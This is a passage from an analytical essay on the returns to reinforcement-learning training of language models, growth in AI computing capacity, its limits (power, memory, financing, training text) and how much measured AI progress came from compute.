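The effects of the changes to the algorithm are the least certain. In the early tests, each change got only about 4,000 GPU-hours, so Khatri and colleagues had to extrapolate its asymptote. They then combined the best choices, removed them one at a time, and trained each version for 16,000 GPU-hours. Most versions reached about the same asymptote and differed mainly in speed. The paper's summary says the choice of problems mostly affects speed, although the early test of dropping easy problems had suggested that it affects the asymptote.

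Larger models and longer chains of thought seem to raise the ceiling on performance more reliably. Both use a lot of compute, so more computing power can overcome the limit of a particular training run, but only if developers spend it on a better starting model or longer attempts, and not just on more steps of the same training.

### Straight lines on a logarithmic axis

Several studies from 2026 describe the returns to RL training with a simpler, logarithmic law. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports this pattern for a commercial model. The model's one-try accuracy and pass@16 on the training problems both rose with the logarithm of the number of training steps, and it also improved smoothly on tasks it hadn't trained on. The announcement gives no compute figures, so outsiders can't compare the slope with OpenAI's.

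The straight line and the S-curve don't really conflict. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) derives the straight line as an approximation to the middle of Khatri's S-curve. Most of the paper's runs ended before performance levelled off, so they can't show where the ceiling is.

Their experiment used chess because a full set of training runs with large language models would have cost too much. They pre-trained small models, with 5 million to 1 billion parameters, on records of human games. They then trained the models on examples of reasoning written out as possible sequences of moves, and finally used RL on chess puzzles. A model earned a reward only if it got every move right. By varying both pre-training and RL, the researchers could see how pre-training affected the results of RL.

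Models that predicted human moves better after pre-training scored higher after the same amount of RL training. They also tended to gain more from each further tenfold increase in RL training, and this gain rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of pre-training tokens. The researchers found both patterns again when they trained a language model with 1 billion parameters on mathematics.

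This is a problem for Ord's millionfold figure, which treats the slope as fixed. A company with a much larger budget wouldn't spend all of it on RL training of an old base model. In the chess experiment, RL's share of compute in the best split rose with the total budget, from 5% to 32% for one model size, but pre-training still took most of the compute. These models were thousands of times smaller than commercial ones, so the percentages may not carry over. It probably still makes sense to put part of a larger budget into pre-training, since a better base model raises both the starting level and the returns from RL.

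In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) trained 63 models with up to 72 billion parameters and found yet another curve, with the error rate falling as a power law in compute. Larger models improved faster, though the advantage of extra size shrank above 32 billion parameters. If the power law held indefinitely, a model could approach a perfect score, but Khatri's failed power-law fit is a good reason to doubt that it would.

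Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested how far such curves can predict. They trained Qwen3-14B, an open Chinese model, on 48,000 mathematics problems in one run and added 5,000 coding problems in another. They fitted a straight line and an S-curve to the first 200 steps, then continued training to step 350, using nearly twice as much compute in total as at step 200.

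Neither law fit both runs better. The run with only mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the run with added coding problems began to level off, as expected from the S-curve. Forecasts were good for mathematics and for the average across benchmarks, but much less reliable for coding and planning. The fitted ceilings were even less reliable. On one coding benchmark, the ceiling for the second run was 48.5% when the researchers measured compute in GPU-hours and 38.0% when they counted training steps.

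On the 2024 AIME, the mathematics run gained about 13 points per tenfold increase in compute, close to the 15 to 17 that Ord read from OpenAI's charts. Ord's figure is therefore fairly typical for a run of this kind. Adding the coding problems changed the training set by only about 10%, but it raised the gain to about 22 points, making the slope two thirds steeper.

Predictions seem to hold over a wider range for conventional RL agents, which learn without a language model. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) reports reliable extrapolation of their Elo ratings over a factor of up to 100, while the public tests with language models cover only a factor of two or three.

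### Whether RL training adds ability

A rising score doesn't show whether RL training has taught a model anything new. Yue and colleagues concluded that it mostly hadn't, because base models overtook their RL-trained versions when both had many attempts. The base model could also solve almost all the AIME problems that its RL-trained version could. As one model trained, its one-try accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, but its pass@256, the share of problems it solved at least once in 256 tries, kept falling.

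Yue and colleagues tried several ways to close the gap. Six RL algorithms gave similar results, and increasing the number of attempts per training problem from 8 to 32 helped only slightly. Making the trained model's answers more random didn't close the gap either. Training a small model to imitate a stronger one did extend the range of problems the small model could solve, but this requires a stronger model to exist already. The researchers left open whether much more RL training would change the result.

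There is some evidence that more reinforcement learning can extend a model's reasoning abilities. ProRL, a 2025 experiment that Khatri and colleagues describe, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for about 2,000 steps on a mix of tasks, and reported solution strategies beyond the base model's abilities. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) proposes that both sides are right about different stages of training, because early training exploits what already works and can narrow a model's range, while longer training encourages exploration and can widen it.

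*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* also found a gain late in training. Most of the early improvement came from putting answers in the required format. But when the researchers restarted training after an apparent plateau, accuracy rose from 30% to 41% over another 2,000 steps, even under lenient marking. The model's reasoning did improve, though modestly for so many steps.

Gains on some problems and losses on others can also hide each other. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked problems that the base model had failed 256 times in a row. After RL training, the model could solve some of them, but it could no longer solve a larger number of other problems. Training on problems that the model already often solved tended to do the most damage.

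Cheng and colleagues found both outcomes with the same models. The table shows the share of problems that Qwen3-14B solved at least once in 1,024 attempts, before and after RL training. GPQA-Diamond contains difficult science questions, and BoxNet contains planning puzzles about moving colored boxes to their targets.

| Benchmark | Base model | After mathematics | After mathematics and coding |
|---|---|---|---|
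| MATH500 | 97.8% | 96.6% | 95.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 90.0% | 83.3% | 86.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 76.7% | 83.3% | 90.0% |
| CodeContests | 63.1% | 63.7% | 60.5% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 100.0% | 97.5% | 98.5% |
| BoxNet | 34.0% | 51.0% | 67.0% |

One-try accuracy rose on all six benchmarks in both runs, so it did not predict whether coverage would rise or fall. Gemma 3, a Google model that Cheng's team also trained on mathematics, lost a little coverage on four of the six benchmarks. On BoxNet its coverage rose from 16% to 30%, even though its one-try accuracy fell from 9.1% to 7.3%. After training, it solved more puzzles but was less reliable on the ones it could already solve.

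Some of these changes mean very little. Each AIME has only 30 problems, and the mathematics run lost two from 2024 and gained two from 2025. The base model had solved one of the lost problems in only three of 1,024 attempts and the other in only one, so luck could easily explain the difference. GPQA-Diamond is multiple choice, so a model that varies its answers can get nearly every question right by guessing if it has enough attempts. The base model's perfect score is therefore weak evidence of its knowledge of science.

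Other changes are too large to be luck. On one CodeContests problem, the base model wrote a correct program in 375 of 1,024 attempts. After training on mathematics and coding, the model never solved it, because every program it wrote was too slow. Gemma improved from no successes to 749 on one BoxNet puzzle. RL training can clearly make a model lose a useful method or become good at something it almost never managed before.

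It is much harder to show that the model couldn't solve a problem at all before RL. Even after 1,024 failures, the true chance of success could be as high as 0.29%. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) warns against treating Pass@N at large $N$ as a perfect measure of what a base model can do. Cheng and colleagues also proved, in a simplified model of training, that coverage can rise or fall when RL only changes how often a model chooses strategies it already has.

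The researchers also looked for new strategies directly, by having another AI model sort solutions to 240 problems by method. RL training reduced the average number of methods per problem from 3.24 to 2.66, but 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a method that hadn't appeared in the base model's 16 attempts. Sixteen attempts is a small sample, so a method that the base model uses 10% of the time would still be missing from it about 19% of the time.

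The chess experiment shows the effects of RL training in more detail because the researchers could calculate the model's probability for every legal move. On easy puzzles, training mostly reinforced correct moves that the model already favored. On hard ones, it sometimes raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three, but it also made wrong moves more likely. Models learned to consider more alternatives without looking further ahead, and they still did poorly on lines longer than five moves.

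For someone using Gemma to plan, going from less than 0.3% to 73% on a puzzle is a new ability, regardless of what was hidden in the base model. The losses matter just as much, because more RL compute can improve the average while removing some of the rare successes that a large search depends on. Meta takes its rising pass@16 as a sign that Muse Spark avoided this problem, but Yue's base models often needed tens or hundreds of attempts to catch up with the RL-trained models, so 16 may be too few to tell.

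### The supply of checkable problems

Training in one subject often does little to improve performance in others. After RL training on mathematics, Qwen3-14B improved from 29% to 35% on a coding benchmark, but fell from 66% to 60% at following precise instructions and from 31% to 23% at using software tools. Tan's models improved at unfamiliar mathematics but barely improved at coding or science, and the larger ones got worse at logic puzzles. To match the broad gains of a new GPT generation, developers would probably need to use RL training in many subjects, each of which requires a large supply of problems with checkable answers.

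Problems also wear out as a model improves. With DeepSeek's scoring rule, a group of 16 attempts teaches the model something only if some succeed and some fail. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of that is

$$1-p^{16}-(1-p)^{16}.$$

At $p=0.5$ nearly every group is useful, but at $p=0.99$ only 15% are, so developers have to keep replacing problems that have become easy.

Repeating training problems makes a limited supply go much further. Tan and colleagues kept the total amount of training fixed and used fewer distinct problems, repeating each one more often. Using each problem up to 25 times did no clear harm, but at 100 times the model began to overfit, learning the training problems at the expense of new ones. Khatri's team also found that using fewer problems per training step and more attempts at each, between 8 and 32, didn't change the curve much.

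A factor of 25 is useful, but if developers used the extra compute only for more practice, growth of fourfold a year would exhaust it in a little over two years. They can also spend compute on larger models and longer attempts, which don't need more problems. Khatri's runs repeatedly used the same 52,000 or so mathematics problems, so a shortage of new problems may have caused part of the levelling off. The study didn't test this by adding new problems to a run that had flattened.

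In May 2025, Epoch AI warned of a possible shortage of training tasks and was unsure how well training on mathematics and code would carry over to less clear-cut work. By February 2026, it thought that better and more varied tasks had probably been a large part of the progress in RL training. That suggests developers had found ways to expand the supply of tasks, though it doesn't show how long they can keep doing so.

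### The forecast of a slowdown

Epoch AI's May 2025 article also forecast when growth in RL compute would slow. OpenAI had used ten times as much RL compute for o3 as for o1, and released o3 four months after o1. If developers kept increasing RL compute tenfold every few months, it would catch up with the compute used in the largest training runs, perhaps within a year. After that, it could grow only as fast as total training compute, about fourfold a year.

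It was uncertain how much computing power RL training used before it was scaled up. Epoch AI estimated that DeepSeek-R1's RL training used about $6\times10^{23}$ FLOP, or a fifth of the compute used to pre-train its base model. It estimated about $10^{23}$ FLOP for an Nvidia model and less than $10^{20}$ for a small Microsoft one, though both were also trained on reasoning written by other models. If RL compute grew tenfold every three to five months from DeepSeek-R1's level, it would reach $10^{26}$ FLOP, the scale of the largest training runs, in about 7 to 11 months.

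Estimates of DeepSeek's RL compute vary. Khatri and colleagues report that R1-Zero, the version trained without examples of reasoning, used 100,000 GPU-hours of RL training, or 3.75% of its pre-training compute. That is about a fifth of Epoch AI's estimate for the closely related R1. But if RL compute grows tenfold every few months, a fivefold error changes the date by only two to four months.

If growth in RL compute slowed from tenfold every four months, or a thousandfold a year, to fourfold a year, the yearly gain from added compute would fall by 80% on a logarithmic curve. On Ord's reading of the o1 chart, it would drop from about 50 points a year to 10. Epoch AI said that reasoning models might keep improving quickly even so, because better data and algorithms could have caused most of their progress so far.

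Within about two months, xAI gave the first sign that RL training had caught up. A chart it showed at the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested that the company had used about as much compute for RL training as for pre-training. In October 2025, Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic hadn't quite reached the same point but were probably close. If xAI's chart is accurate, the company could no longer multiply its RL training without greatly increasing its total training compute.

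## How fast computing capacity is growing

How much further developers can scale RL training now depends on their total compute, which depends on how many chips they can buy or rent and how good those chips are. Epoch AI publishes detailed estimates of both and measures computing capacity in H100-equivalents, named after the Nvidia chip that companies used most in 2023 and 2024. Its *AI Chip Sales* converts other chips to this unit by comparing each chip's peak 8-bit operations per second with the H100's. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

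Nvidia doesn't consistently publish how many chips of each type it sells, so Epoch AI estimates the numbers from the company's revenue. It splits the revenue among chip types with the help of comments in Nvidia's earnings reports, then divides by chip prices. For the last quarter of 2024, it estimates that Nvidia sold about 680,000 H100 and H200 chips, with a 90% range of 580,000 to 800,000.

Epoch AI's *AI scaling* collects the main growth rates measured in 2026, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* adds one for electric power.

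| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| New AI computing capacity, worldwide | 2.5-fold | 9 months |
| Computing capacity of the largest data center | 3.3-fold | 7 months |
| Power capacity of the largest data center | 2.3-fold | 10 months |
| Worldwide capacity to run AI agents | 4.6-fold | 5 to 6 months |
| Anthropic's spending on compute | 4-fold | 6 months |
| OpenAI's spending on compute | 3-fold | 7 to 8 months |

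The worldwide figure covers chips sold each quarter, not the total in existence. Epoch AI notes that these additions grew about sixfold in 2023, after ChatGPT set off a rush for chips, and have grown 2.5-fold a year since. Growth may be slowing further, but the evidence isn't statistically significant, and buyers may just have been waiting for Nvidia's next generation of chips.

Total capacity has grown faster than annual additions, about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. By the end of 2025, companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents, roughly 13 million of them that year. If additions keep growing 2.5-fold a year, growth in the total will slow to 2.7-fold in 2026 and 2.6-fold in 2027.

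The capacity of the largest data center grew from 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024, at xAI's Colossus 1, to 760,000 in May 2026, at Meta's Prometheus, doubling about every seven months. Epoch AI also lists planned sites, including Colossus 2 with 1.1 million in July 2026 and Meta's Hyperion with 3.7 million at the start of 2028. Growth between those two sites would be slower, doubling about every 10 months, but companies may still announce larger data centers or finish late.

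In one year, capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold, while raw 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. Epoch AI calculated the higher figure by combining chip sales with an index of how well chips run AI models. Agent capacity probably grew faster because running agents depends heavily on how fast a chip can move data, and newer chips have improved more at that than at arithmetic.

Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Some of the increase probably reflects higher prices, because hourly chip rental prices rose about 30% in early 2026.

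### More chips, better chips and a larger share

In Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Josh You estimates that AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year. If new capacity grows 2.5-fold a year, spending on chips must then be growing about 1.9-fold:

$$2.5 \approx 1.3 \times 1.9.$$

On a logarithmic scale, about 70% of the growth comes from bigger budgets and 30% from cheaper computation. Sutton's argument rested on cheaper computation, which by itself would increase the computing capacity added each year only 1.3-fold.

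In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped 65% more of them than in the previous quarter. The total computing power of the chips shipped doubled, so the average chip was only about 20% more powerful. In the largest data centers, computing capacity grows 3.3-fold a year and electrical power 2.3-fold, so compute per watt grows about 1.4-fold a year.

The leading laboratories' computing capacity has grown faster than the world's total, so their share has risen. OpenAI had roughly 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 and 1.7 million at the end of 2025, a fourfold increase each year. The world's total tripled in 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI together still probably used only 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of that year. Much of the rest ran other companies' models or the recommendation systems that choose posts and advertisements.

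By You's calculation, if the two companies start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple theirs every year while the world total triples, they will have 40% after two and a half years and over 80% after five. After that, they can grow only as fast as the world total. For them to keep quadrupling, with chips improving 30% a year, the industry would have to triple its spending every year.

The extra growth from a larger share has a fixed limit, which it may reach around 2030. Spending has a softer limit set by the size of the economy. Chip improvements could continue the longest, if engineers keep finding them, but they contribute the least to growth.

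### Why demand for tokens may outrun supply

More chips don't necessarily mean more compute for each question. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) compares the number of tokens the world's chips could produce with the number people seem to want.

On the supply side, Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla imagined all of Nvidia's newest chips at the end of 2025, about 40% of world capacity, running one large open model, Kimi K2.6. The model first processes the whole prompt at once, which mainly takes arithmetic. It then generates one token at a time, and for every token the chips must fetch the model's 500 gigabytes of parameters from memory. On a rack of chips, one fetch can serve hundreds of users. But the chips must also fetch stored data about each user's text, which can't be shared and grows with the length of the text.

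| Length of prompt | Output tokens per second, worldwide |
|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million |

A prompt 16 times as long therefore cuts output by a factor of 40. This hurts coding agents, which read long files and keep long records of their own work. Emberson and Sevilla adjusted these estimates to fit 111 real test runs, but the estimates depend on the choice of model.

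They estimated that supply grows 3.4-fold a year, but had only rough proxies for demand. Google's token volume has been growing about tenfold a year, as has an estimate of the total for all providers. They also calculated that if every software engineer who uses AI daily used it as heavily as staff at Meta or Apple, that alone would take 200 million to 4 billion output tokens per second. The chips could supply this with short prompts, but perhaps not with very long ones.

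At these growth rates, demand relative to supply nearly triples every year. Even a fivefold surplus would disappear in about 18 months.

The tenfold figure is the weak point, because a token from a tiny model that summarizes search results counts the same as a token from the best model available, and nobody outside the companies knows the mix. Still, by spring 2026 Anthropic was cutting users' quotas at busy times. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) also reported that the industry wasn't buying enough compute to meet demand, because usage was growing faster than costs were falling.

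The optimists' arithmetic requires compute per question to grow as fast as total compute. If tokens grow tenfold a year and capacity 3.4-fold, the compute available for each token falls by two thirds a year. Developers then need more efficient models just to maintain the same service. Customers willing to pay more could still get longer reasoning, while most people would move to smaller models. These smaller models may be good enough, since they have been quickly catching up with the large models of a year or so before.

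### What could slow the buildout

**Electricity.** According to *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, the chips that Epoch AI tracks would draw over 10 gigawatts, about twice New York City's average consumption. That excludes cooling and other equipment in the data centers. OpenAI's data centers had 0.2 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. If this tripled every year until the end of 2030, OpenAI alone would need about 460 gigawatts, close to the average electricity consumption of the United States. OpenAI expects slower growth. It forecasts a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027, and reaching 12 gigawatts would mean growing 2.5-fold a year.

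The more immediate problem is getting power to a particular place by a particular date. A developer needs a large grid connection, permits and equipment, and few sites have all three. Anthropic is addressing this by using several developers at once, with 1.43 gigawatts spread over five sites.

AI chips need fast memory to feed them data, and data centers also need a lot of ordinary memory. The blogger Martin Alderson reports in *Is the AI compute crunch here?* that the price of one common type of memory rose from 110 to 415 dollars between May and December 2025. He doesn't expect large amounts of new factory capacity until 2028. More money can't add much supply in the short run, because a memory factory takes years to build. The same is true of processors. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, planned to spend up to 56 billion dollars on expansion in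 2026, and Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reports that customers were still asking for more.

Total spending on AI chips and data centers was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. It already takes up most of the big cloud companies' operating profits, so further growth increasingly depends on borrowing.

Lenders have so far been willing to finance this growth. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly 50 billion dollars of debt for data centers and chips for Anthropic, which had less than 9 billion in annualized revenue when it announced the project. Investors lend to a separate company, which buys the chips, leases them to Anthropic, and repays the loan from the lease payments. Broadcom has promised to cover most of any loss on 30 of the 34.5 billion dollars lent for chips. The other 4.5 billion has no such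 promise and carries 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on most of the protected debt. Google gives similar support to the loans for the buildings.

Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit, which seems right for 2026 and 2027. But the lenders relied heavily on guarantees from Broadcom and Google, which profit from the same boom. If demand for AI fell, Anthropic might miss payments just as its guarantors lost business. The sums are also about to get much larger. Epoch AI estimates the capital cost of the 1.1-gigawatt Anthropic-Amazon data center at New Carlisle, Indiana, at $35 billion. At that price, the roughly 10 gigawatts that OpenAI wants to add by the end of 2027 would cost about $320 billion.

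**Training text.** In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the usable stock of public human-written text was about 300 trillion tokens, and that developers would use it all up at some point between 2026 and 2032. A rule of thumb shows what that allows. Efficient pre-training takes about 20 tokens per parameter, and about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token. A run on $D$ tokens therefore uses

$$C = 6 \times \frac{D}{20} \times D = 0.3D^2.$$

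With 300 trillion tokens, $C$ is about $3\times10^{28}$ FLOP. The largest known training run, for Grok 4, used about $5\times10^{26}$, of which roughly half seems to have been RL. Pre-training compute could therefore grow about a hundredfold before the text ran out. At fourfold growth a year, that would take until late 2028. Because $C$ grows with the square of the amount of text, four times the compute needs only twice the text. Developers can also train on text written by models, though this works best where software can check the text.

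AI companies lack data about skilled work that nobody has written down. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* reports that they now spend billions of dollars a year on outside data, compared with tens of billions on compute. Tom Davidson of Forethought expects money to solve the problem, partly because humans learn from far less data, which shows that it's possible. Tom Reed, formerly of the research group GovAI, doubts that money can solve it quickly. He suspects that even if every TSMC employee wore a camera and narrated their work, developers would need months of recordings before they could start, and their first attempt to use them would fail. The constraint may therefore be time and experts, neither of which grows 2.5-fold a year.

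### Have GPUs nearly stopped improving?

Tim Dettmers, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, thinks hardware is close to a limit. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (December 2025), he argues that smaller transistors make arithmetic more efficient, but a chip also has to move numbers from memory to where it uses them, which gets slower and less efficient with distance. Memory already takes up most of a modern chip. Manufacturers could easily add far more arithmetic units, Dettmers argues, but the units would sit idle waiting for data.

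Dettmers claims that GPUs, the type of chip Nvidia makes, reached their best performance for the money around 2018. Since then, manufacturers have relied on one-time improvements, such as special circuits for matrix multiplication, faster memory, and less precise numbers. Going from 16-bit to 8-bit and then to 4-bit numbers made arithmetic much more efficient each time. Dettmers, who researches low-precision numbers, says that reducing precision further brings only trade-offs. He expects the gains from better ways of connecting chips in a rack to run out in 2026 or 2027.

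Dettmers argues that steady progress requires exponentially growing compute, which exponential improvements in GPUs provided until recently. Without those improvements, costs have to grow exponentially instead, and he expected scaling to continue for "maybe one, maybe two more years".

Dan Fu, a professor at the University of California, San Diego, and a vice president at the cloud company Together AI, replied that week. According to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), he argued that developers waste most of their hardware's capacity. Leading training runs often reach only about 20% of the chips' theoretical speed, and running the finished models often reaches less than 10%. He added that developers had trained current models on older chips, so those models did not yet show the effect of clusters of more than 100,000 of the newest chips.

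The gain from Fu's first point is smaller than it sounds. Perfect use of the chips would give a fivefold gain in training, but nobody gets close to that. If 65% is achievable, the figure Emberson and Sevilla found for the arithmetic in their test runs, the gain is about threefold. That equals little more than a year of growth at 2.5-fold a year, and developers can make this gain only once. It may come soon, though. On The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), Fu said that AI agents had become useful even for writing the low-level programs that control GPUs, where much of the waste arises.

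Dettmers's date of 2018 looks too early. In Epoch AI's price estimates, Nvidia's H100, launched in 2022, costs about twice as much as its predecessor, the A100, but performs 3.2 times as many 8-bit operations. That is 50% more per dollar at the same precision. All or part of the 4.6-fold rise in capacity for agents also came after his essay. But he is right that most of the growth in capacity now comes from spending, so continued growth in 2026 doesn't refute him. A better test will be whether compute per dollar still improves by 30% a year once 4-bit arithmetic and rack-level improvements are standard.

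### How earlier forecasts about compute turned out

Between 2012 and 2018, the compute used in record-breaking training runs doubled every 3.4 months. In *AI and Compute*, published in January 2022, Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) argued that cost, chip supply and engineering difficulties made this pace unsustainable, and that progress over the next decade couldn't rely on compute alone.

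The report was right about the trend. Doubling every 3.4 months is more than elevenfold growth a year, whereas Epoch AI finds about fivefold annual growth since 2020 for leading language models. Over five years, these rates compound to factors of about 200,000 and 3,000. The slower rate was still enough to take the field from GPT-3 to reasoning models, so anyone who took the report to mean that compute would soon stop mattering was wrong.

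A later CSET report, *Scaling AI*, reported initial signs that growth in the compute for the largest models was slowing. In its example of diminishing returns, raising a training budget from $10 million to $100 million increased the share of AI-written programs that passed their tests from about 65% to 75%, and a trillion dollars would have raised it to only 90%. The report noted that people had already beaten those numbers by using existing models more cleverly. The concern about budgets was premature, given what companies have spent since.

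In August 2024, Epoch AI forecast that a training run of about $2\times10^{29}$ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, with electricity and chip production as the tightest limits. That is 400 times the compute of Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. To reach that scale by the end of 2030, the compute used in the largest runs needs to triple every year.

Companies rarely publish training compute now, so outsiders can't check directly whether runs are on course for Epoch AI's forecast, but they can make estimates from planned data centers. An H100 can perform about $2\times10^{15}$ 8-bit operations per second. If Meta used all 3.7 million H100-equivalents planned for Hyperion for 100 days, at 20% of their theoretical speed, the run would total about $1.3\times10^{28}$ FLOP. Reaching the forecast would take almost 16 times as much three years later, and growth of 2.5-fold a year would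 give a factor of 15.6. The forecast therefore still looks achievable, but with little room for delay unless developers use their chips better, train for longer or link several sites.

### Two paths to 2030

Two projections compare continued growth in spending with flat spending. Both start from the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 and assume that additions grow 2.5-fold in 2026. In the fast projection, additions keep growing at that rate. In the slow projection, spending stays at a trillion dollars a year after 2026, so additions grow only as chips get cheaper, by 1.3-fold a year.

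| | Fast path | Slow path |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in yearly additions after 2026 | 2.5-fold | 1.3-fold |
| Total sold by the end of 2030, in H100-equivalents | 2.2 billion | 320 million |
| Multiple of the 2025 total | 108 | 16 |
| Spending in 2030 | 14 trillion dollars | 1 trillion dollars |
| Power for the chips alone | about 270 gigawatts | about 60 gigawatts |

These rough numbers don't subtract chips that wear out, and they are based on compute per watt continuing to improve 1.4-fold a year. If Dettmers is right that compute per dollar will stop improving after 2026, the 2030 total for the same spending would be about 40% lower on the slow path and nearly 60% lower on the fast path, where companies buy a larger share of the chips in the later years.

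In 2030, the fast path would cost about 12% of the world's present output. Spending that much seems unlikely unless AI has already made the economy much larger. The slow path would still increase computing capacity 16-fold by 2030. That is 1.2 orders of magnitude, compared with two on the fast path, so if gains grow with the logarithm of capacity, the slow path would bring about 60% of the fast path's gain. Most of that would come early, with capacity growing only 1.4-fold in 2030.

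The leading laboratories' compute could grow faster than the slow path suggests. If Anthropic and OpenAI raised their share of the world's compute from 20% to 80% over the same five years, their compute would grow about 64-fold even if the world's spending did not increase after 2026, though they could make this fourfold gain in share only once.

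## How much of measured AI progress came from compute

Even on the slow path, AI companies would have 16 times as much computing capacity in 2030 as in 2025. How much that would improve capabilities depends partly on how much past progress came from compute. Chess programmers could measure compute's contribution by running an old program on a new computer. Hardly anyone runs the equivalent test on large language models, because training an obsolete design at full scale would be very expensive and produce a model nobody wants. Researchers instead have to infer compute's contribution from models that differ in several ways at once.

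### Dividing the credit

The usual approach treats a better method as if it were extra compute. If a new method reaches the same performance with a third of the compute, a developer who adopts it in effect has three times as much. Effective compute is then

$$E = C \times A,$$

where $C$ is physical compute and $A$ is the efficiency of current methods relative to some starting year. On a logarithmic scale the two contributions add up. If compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency 2.8-fold, effective compute grows 14-fold, and physical compute supplies about 61% of that growth.

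*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) is the source of the estimate that algorithmic efficiency improved 2.8-fold a year. The study fitted a curve to more than 200 language model test results from 2012 to 2023, allowing efficiency to improve over time. The compute needed to predict text equally well halved about every eight months, though the data were consistent with anything from 5 to 14 months. The study attributed 60% to 95% of the total improvement to greater compute and the rest to better algorithms. Its data end before reasoning models existed, so these estimates describe progress in pre-training.

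Ho's estimate implies that methods became about 22,000 times more efficient over those years. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to account for this gain in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They removed the main innovations of the period from small models and measured how much worse the models became. Together, the innovations they tested improved efficiency by less than a factor of ten. Others that they found in the literature added less than another factor of ten, leaving more than 99% of the supposed gain unexplained.

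Gundlach and colleagues found most of the gain when they trained models of different sizes. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, has a small advantage over its predecessor in small models and a much larger one in big models. Once they allowed for this, they could account for a 6,930-fold gain, most of it from the switch to transformers.

A small difference in slope is enough to produce this effect. Suppose the avoidable part of a model's error falls as $C^{-0.05}$ with an old method and as $C^{-0.06}$ with a new one. Ignoring constants, the old method then needs $C^{1.2}$ compute to match what the new one does with $C$, so the saving is

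$$\frac{C^{1.2}}{C} = C^{0.2}.$$

Every thousandfold increase in compute makes the new method's saving four times as large. (The exponents are invented for illustration.)

When a method pays off only at scale, no single number describes its share of the credit. Imagine these four test scores:

| | Small computer | Large computer |
|---|---|---|
| Old method | 20 | 40 |
| New method | 25 | 70 |

Progress from the top left to the bottom right is 50 points. If the larger computer is introduced first, it adds 20 points and the method adds 30. If the method is introduced first, it adds 5 points and the computer adds 45. Compute's share is therefore 40% or 90%, depending on the order, and the average is 65%. This ambiguity is one of several causes of the wide range in Ho's estimate, and a perfect dataset would not remove it.

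If the best methods gain their advantage from scale, flat compute budgets would also slow algorithmic progress, at least the kind that Gundlach's team measured. Algorithmic progress would be unaffected only if methods saved the same factor of compute at every scale. The team concluded that methods for small models had improved far less than people assumed.

### What reasoning was worth in compute

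Epoch AI used the same conversion in 2025 to express o1's improvement in terms of compute. It fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores of OpenAI's non-reasoning GPT models against their pre-training compute, then estimated how much compute such a model would need to match o1. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, it would need about nine times the pre-training compute of GPT-4o, the model o1 was probably built on. That equals 16 months of scaling if compute grows fivefold each year. OpenAI likely achieved the same improvement with less than 20% more training compute.

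The gain on mathematics tests was similar, at roughly tenfold. For Anthropic's step from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, estimates ranged from no gain to a hundredfold, with a middle estimate of tenfold. On a logarithmic scale, about half of that gain came from the training and half from longer reasoning, so a tenfold gain would be about threefold from each.

Some of the apparent improvement in method comes from inference compute. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor even without extended thinking, and extended thinking multiplied that by another 10 to 20. This may be why Ord attributed most of the same model's lead to longer chains of thought. He compared answers of equal length, whereas Epoch AI counted the first two- to threefold increase in length as part of the training.

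Epoch AI called its own estimates highly uncertain. It had few models to fit, some may have been trained on the test questions, and it could only guess which ordinary model each reasoning model came from. Pre-training methods were also improving along the curve, which probably made the ninefold figure too low. About a tenth of the benchmarks it examined showed no improvement from reasoning. Reasoning hardly helped models guess where a photograph was taken or write fiction. It helps most on questions with checkable answers, which make up most benchmarks, so the average gain in ordinary work is probably smaller.

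CSET's cost extrapolation linked training budgets to the share of AI-written programs that worked, but it covered only one way of using a model. It failed because better use of existing models soon produced higher success rates than it predicted.

By April 2026 the change was visible in the overall trend. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* examined four measures of capability and found an acceleration in three. Those three were best fitted by two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, a machine-learning test called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Developers had started using more inference compute and more reinforcement learning at about the same time, so the trends can't show which mattered more.

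### The GPT-4.5 episode

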